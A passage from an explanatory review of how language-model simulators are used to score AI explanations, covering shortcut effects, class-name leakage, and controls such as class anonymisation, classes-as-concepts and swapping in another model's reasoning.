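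Ten people, each working for 40 hours, also made predictions on five of the topics. Overall, no type of explanation clearly helped the people or GPT-4. But on the hiring topic, rationales and highlighted words helped people, while GPT-4 did equally well without these explanations. GPT-4 predicted better than people on almost every topic. Mills and colleagues concluded that their benchmark is more likely to miss a useful explanation than to rate a useless one as useful.

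### Would a stronger simulator behave differently?

The evidence for the shortcut hypothesis comes mostly from four simulators with at most 15 billion parameters. They answered without step-by-step reasoning, on datasets that were almost certainly in their training data. The researchers say that larger or better models may behave differently. GPT-4o-mini showed a similar pattern in 2025, so the pattern is not confined to open-weight models, but much stronger models were available by late 2026.

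Stronger simulators, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, respond to explanations in the counterfactual test by Mayne and colleagues. Explanations raised average accuracy in 89 of the 90 combinations of simulator and task model. GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 83.2%, cutting its errors by about 24%.

Some failures in that study are even better evidence that simulators use explanations. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to drive on, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved. All five simulators had read the explanation, and all predicted wrongly. On these dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma 3 models lowered simulators' accuracy overall. They would not have lowered the accuracy of a simulator that ignored them,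 although extra text can also distract a simulator without persuading it.

These results don't contradict the shortcut hypothesis, because the explanation was far more relevant in this test than in ConSim's. The simulator saw the explanation and, in most of the datasets, predicted the answer for a person who differed from the original in at most two features. When Mayne and colleagues allowed up to five differences, the normalised gain from Qwen3-32B's explanations fell. In ConSim's test, the new texts may share only the task with the explained ones. Neither study tested a strong reasoning model on ConSim's classification task. Such a model might apply an explanation more skilfully, but it might also be more confident in its own answer.

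### Choosing items that defeat the shortcut

The replication recommends over-sampling the task model's errors. In a two-class task, though, making errors more than half of the set would create a new shortcut, because a simulator could beat chance by always choosing the opposite of the true label. That strategy would score 80% on a set with 80% errors, but no better than chance if errors were exactly half of the set.

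Balancing does not remove the errors that the simulator shares with the task model, which is how a simulator given only the class names could score 70%. A researcher could have several other models label the texts first and keep only the errors that most of them do not make. This would also discard many mislabelled texts, but the remaining items would be less typical of what users see. Even simple balancing gives each error 19 times the weight of a correct prediction when the classifier is 95% accurate, so the score does not estimate how well a user would predict the classifier in ordinary use.

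The other recommendation is to use new or difficult tasks that a simulator cannot solve from what it learned in training. A simulator may have memorised the labels of a well-known dataset, and then choosing harder-looking texts from it would not help. Invented tasks, such as the alien patients in Nofshin and colleagues' study, avoid this problem. But they leave the simulator with less background knowledge than many real users, who already know a good deal about film reviews and dentists before they see an explanation.

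## Which further controls show that an explanation is about the model?

An explanation can raise a simulator's accuracy by teaching the task, for example by supplying a fact needed to answer the question. It can also reveal a label, either by giving the answer away or by showing what the answer options mean. Finally, it can describe the particular model being explained, for example by stating that a classifier counts Indian place names towards "dentist". Only this third kind of explanation gives the simulator information about the model, but the simulatability gain includes the improvement from all three, because subtracting the no-explanation baseline removes only the accuracy the simulator had without the explanation.

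### Hiding the class names

Poché and colleagues used class anonymisation in ConSim to stop simulators from solving the task themselves. The prompt lists the classes as Class_0, Class_1 and so on instead of "surgeon" or "nurse", and the simulator must answer with one of these labels. The texts and the words that describe each concept stay the same.

Without learning examples or an explanation, the simulator's score should fall to chance. The simulator might separate the surgeons from the nurses perfectly, but nothing in its input would show which group is Class_0. If the *k* classes are numbered at random, its label for a text will match the task model's output once in *k* times on average.

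Replacing class names with numbers hides their meaning only if the numbers are random. The newer prompt format in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* keeps each class's number from its dataset, and film-review datasets usually code negative as 0 and positive as 1. A simulator could guess what Class_0 means from that convention. Shuffling the numbers for every test would prevent this.

In ConSim, explanations made little difference to GPT-4o-mini's scores with real class names, but with anonymous names some concept methods scored significantly above the baseline. The 2026 replication found a similar pattern with Qwen-3.5-9B. It compared eight entries, including the baseline, and found that 10 of the 28 pairwise differences were significant with visible names and 24 with hidden names.

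ConSim's rankings pool prompts that name the classes with prompts that keep them anonymous. In the comparison of GPT-4o-mini with two Gemini models, half of the explanation prompts had anonymous classes. The methods barely differed when the names were visible, so the anonymous prompts probably determined much of the order. The three simulators may therefore have agreed mainly on which concepts make the hidden classes easiest to recognise.

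### An explanation that only names the classes

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tests this possibility with a deliberately empty explanation called classes-as-concepts. Its one concept for each class is the class's name. When class names are visible, the explanation redundantly links the concept "surgeon" to the class "surgeon". If the names are hidden, it links "surgeon" to Class_0, which reveals to the simulator which class that label stands for.

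Suppose a classifier sorts biographies into surgeons (Class_0), nurses (Class_1) and teachers (Class_2), but labels everyone whose biography mentions Ohio a teacher. The simulator has to predict the classifier's label for "She repairs heart valves at a children's hospital." Without an explanation, it can infer that she is a surgeon but not which label surgeons get. With a key to what the labels mean, it correctly predicts Class_0. If the biography also mentioned Ohio, the simulator would still predict Class_0 from the key, but the classifier would output Class_2.

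Suppose the test has 100 biographies, 10 of which mention Ohio, and the prompt contains no learning examples. A simulator that knows the class names matches the classifier on 66 of the 100, including 4 of the 10 that mention Ohio.

| Explanation | Correct, names visible | Correct, names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 33 |
| Key to the class names | 66 | 66 |
| "Texts that mention Ohio get Class_2" (or "teacher") | 72 | 40 |

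The rule about Ohio is the only explanation that contains information about the classifier. When the names are visible, the rule raises the simulator's score by 6 points and the key doesn't raise it at all. When the names are hidden, the rule raises the score by 7 points and the key raises it by 33. The rule's gain is 7 points because the simulator gets all 10 Ohio texts right and guesses a third of the other 90 correctly.

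The real results follow the same pattern. With visible names, classes-as-concepts did not differ significantly from the no-explanation baseline (the difference was 0.2 points). With hidden names, it significantly beat every other entry, including the best real method, SAE, by 2.2 points and the baseline by 13.8.

SAE's lead over the baseline was therefore 11.6 points, or 84% of what the empty explanation achieved. When the names were visible, no method led the baseline by more than about 2 points. So at least nine of SAE's 11.6 points appeared only when the names were hidden, and a key with no information about the classifier can add that many by itself.

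SAE concepts may still contain some information about the classifier. A method could identify the classes slightly less clearly than the key does and make up some of the difference with information about the classifier, but the anonymised score cannot separate these two contributions. The control also used only one simulator, so the size of the leak may differ for others.

### Why deleting the names is not enough

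Removing the class names from the explanations as well would not solve the problem, as ConSim's published example prompt shows. The prompt describes a classifier of ten occupations using concepts from NMF, and for nine of the ten, at least one concept contains the occupation's own name. One of the concepts for "surgeon" consists of "surgeon", "neurosurgery", "surgery", "surgeons" and "surgical". Removing "surgeon" and "surgeons" would leave "neurosurgery", "surgery" and "surgical", which still identify the class.

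The tenth occupation, "physician", needs no deletion because its name never appears. But its concepts include the words "medicine", "healthcare" and "doctors", and any language model could work out the class from these.

A stricter filter could also remove synonyms and related words, but much of the explanation would go with them. A competent classifier of surgeons probably relies on words such as "surgery", so an accurate explanation has to mention them even though they reveal the label.

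The researchers instead recommend including classes-as-concepts, or a similar control, whenever the class names are hidden. A method that scores higher than this control must provide more than the names. Another option is to leave the names visible, which makes the key useless. However, the simulator can then fall back on its task prior, which brings back the small, hard-to-detect differences between methods that anonymisation was meant to avoid.

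### Another model's reasoning

Another control, for free-text explanations, is to replace the explanation with one written by a different model. If the replacement improves the simulator's predictions just as much, the benefit did not depend on the original model's access to its own workings. Hong and Roth tried this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* with step-by-step reasoning about reading-comprehension questions. GPT-5-mini read one model's reasoning about a question and predicted another model's answer to a second question on the same passage.

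Llama-3-8B's reasoning raised exact-match accuracy by 24.0 points when the target was Llama itself, and by an average of 18.2 points when the target was another model (16.3 for Mistral-7B and 20.1 for Qwen2.5-7B). Hong and Roth conclude from such gaps that the reasoning carries mostly information about the task and some information specific to the model.

The 5.8-point difference is a poor estimate of the model-specific part, because changing whether the author matches the target also changes which model is being predicted. If reasoning from any source helps more with Llama than with Mistral, Llama's reasoning will seem to contain special information about Llama. Mistral's reasoning raised accuracy by 18.4 points when predicting Mistral and by an average of 20.4 when predicting the other two models. The same calculation would imply, absurdly, that this reasoning contains less information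 about its own author than about the others.

A fairer comparison keeps the target the same and changes only the author of the reasoning. Hong and Roth's full results make this possible.

| Model being predicted | Gain from its own reasoning | Gain from the others' reasoning | Own minus average of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.0 | 19.0 (Mistral), 22.8 (Qwen) | 3.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.4 | 16.3 (Llama), 17.4 (Qwen) | 1.5 |
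| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3 | 20.1 (Llama), 21.8 (Mistral) | 1.3 |

Llama's advantage shrinks from 5.8 to 3.1 points. Averaged over the three targets, a model's own reasoning gives a gain of 21.5 points, 2.0 more than other models' reasoning, so other models' reasoning provides about 91% of the benefit.

Even the 2-point difference is uncertain. A model's own reasoning predicted its answers better than another model's reasoning did in all six comparisons, but Qwen's own reasoning beat Mistral's by only 0.4 points, or five of the 1,204 questions. When Hong and Roth scored word overlap instead of exact matches, Mistral's reasoning predicted Qwen's answers slightly better than Qwen's own did. If two sources of reasoning lead to different results on 15% of the questions, the standard error of their difference is √(0.15 / 1204), or about 1.1 points. On that assumption, only the 5-point lead of Llama's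 own reasoning over Mistral's is clearly larger than chance would explain.

Conflicting answers may also have put the other models' reasoning at a disadvantage. Two models sometimes answer the first question differently, and Hong and Roth don't describe limiting the comparison to questions on which the models agree. The simulator might then see Llama's answer next to reasoning that supports a different one. This mismatch could make the simulator's predictions less accurate even if Llama's own reasoning contained no self-knowledge.

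### Why so much of the benefit transfers

Another model's reasoning works nearly as well, perhaps because any reasoning that quotes or summarises the passage supplies facts that the simulator lacks. The published prompts give the simulator, GPT-5-mini, the two questions and the task model's first answer, but not the passage.

In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted that the task model would answer 1890. When it was also given the task model's reasoning, which included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the task model would call the question unanswerable. Any model that had read the passage could have supplied that fact. Giving the simulator the passage both with and without the explanation would remove much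 of this benefit.

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) found a related effect in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*. Giving one reasoning model's chain of thought to other reasoning models often led them to behave in the same way. This would be unlikely if the reasoning described only the peculiarities of the model that produced it.

### Random sentences

The missing passage also complicates the feature attribution results. Quoting the sentence that most influenced Llama's answer raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 16.9 points, but any sentence from the passage might help, since GPT-5-mini hadn't seen it. To test this, Hong and Roth put randomly chosen sentences into the same template, with three random seeds.

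| Evidence in the explanation | Chosen by attribution | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | +16.9 | +4.5 |
| Sentence and key word | +8.9 | +4.0 |

Random sentences produced about a quarter of the gain that the influential sentence did, and nearly half when the explanation also included a key word. Key words alone did poorly, whether they were selected by the attribution method or at random.

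The remaining 12.5 points show that the choice of sentence matters, but not that it reveals anything particular to Llama. When a question is answerable, its answer appears word for word in the passage. For example, when Llama answers "Arthur Woolf" to a question about who patented an engine, the most influential sentence is the one stating that Woolf patented it. A person who knew nothing about Llama would pick the same sentence. A stricter control would predict Llama's behavior from the sentence that most influenced Mistral's answer, or from the sentence that contains the answer. Hong and Roth did not test either, and they ran the random control only on Llama's explanations.

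### When both models gave the same answer

Mayne and colleagues designed a more careful swap to rule out the possibility that any plausible explanation helps the simulator, whichever model wrote it, because it adds context or ties the simulator's predictions to the original answer. For each question, they replaced the model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They kept the target model, its answer and the follow-up question the same.

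In one example from the employee data, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predict that a worker will soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasises the worker's short time at the company, while Claude's cites low pay, an entry-level job, age and education. In the follow-up, the worker has more education and has been at the company longer, and the two models disagree. All five simulators predict each model's answer correctly when given that model's own explanation, and incorrectly when given the other model's.

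The table shows the average normalised gains for the top three models in each family.

| Family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation | Advantage (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

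In every model family, a model's own explanation led to the best predictions. The advantage was smallest on moral dilemmas, at 0.9 points, and largest on breast cancer, at 4.6. With a baseline accuracy of about 72%, these advantages amount to only 0.5 to 1.2 extra correct predictions per hundred. Other families' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the normalised gain, close to the 91% from Hong and Roth's data, although the tasks were very different.

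The paper is unclear about which simulators were excluded. Its main text excludes simulators from both the target's and the explainer's families, but the formula in its appendix excludes only the explainer's family when the explanation comes from another model. If the researchers followed the formula, the two conditions used different mixes of simulators, whose accuracies with explanations range from 77% to 84%. This could affect the measured advantage, which is only about one prediction in a hundred. It is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because no Claude model served as a simulator and Claude's explanations still had an advantage.

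### What the advantage could mean

Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decision-making. Part of the advantage could come from models seeing their own hidden reasoning before they explain themselves. But the Gemma models, which don't produce such reasoning, still had a small advantage, and more reasoning did not consistently increase the advantage in Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2. In a shorter write-up, Mayne, Kang and colleagues add that models may have learned facts about themselves in training. Either source would make the explanation informative about the model, so the distinction matters more for theories of introspection than for scoring explanations.

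The choice of replacement matters more. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tuned models to describe what happens inside themselves and other models. Models explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other models were more capable. The other models also did better the more they resembled the model they were explaining. Mayne and colleagues always took the replacement from a different family, so the advantage they measured may partly reflect traits that a whole family shares. A replacement from the same family would test whether the explanation draws on knowledge of the individual model.

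This control can also be too strict. Two models may both predict heart disease mainly from age and chest pain. If both explanations report this, each accurately describes both models, and swapping them would show no advantage for a model's own explanation. The 5% to 12% of the gain that did not transfer therefore reflects only what distinguishes a model from the others, and the share that accurately describes the model may be larger.

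A simulator may also get no benefit from information that does come from inside the model. *Would this change your answer?* examined unexpected behaviour in real conversations, such as when parameters named "max" and "min" led a model to misstate the range of numbers that a short function returns. The simulator, Claude Opus 4.8, had to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. None of three tools that read the task model's internal activations improved its predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the changed feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated cause and effect in only 0.6% of the cases where the change made a difference.

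### The controls compared

Each control rules out a different confound, so an explanation that passes one may fail another. Hong and Roth used random features as the control for attributions and other models' explanations as the control for step-by-step reasoning, so they didn't test either type of explanation with both controls.

| Control | What it holds fixed | What it rules out | What still gets through |
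|---|---|---|---|
| No-explanation baseline | The simulator, the question and the task model's original answer | Credit for what the simulator already knew | New facts about the task, and leaked labels |
| Leakage split (LAS) | Whether the explanation alone gives away the output | A score that rises only because most explanations leak | Answers read off within the leaking group, and new facts about the task |
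| Class anonymisation | The texts and the task model's outputs | Solving the task from the class names | Explanations that reveal which class is which |
| Class-naming control (classes-as-concepts) | The prompt and the anonymous labels | A lead that comes only from naming the classes | Descriptions that explain the classes better than their names do |
| Random features | The template and the kind of evidence | A benefit from seeing any part of the input | Evidence that matters for the task whichever model answers |
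| Another model's explanation | The model being predicted and, if researchers match them, the answers | A benefit from any plausible explanation of the same answer | Traits shared within a family, if the replacement comes from outside it |
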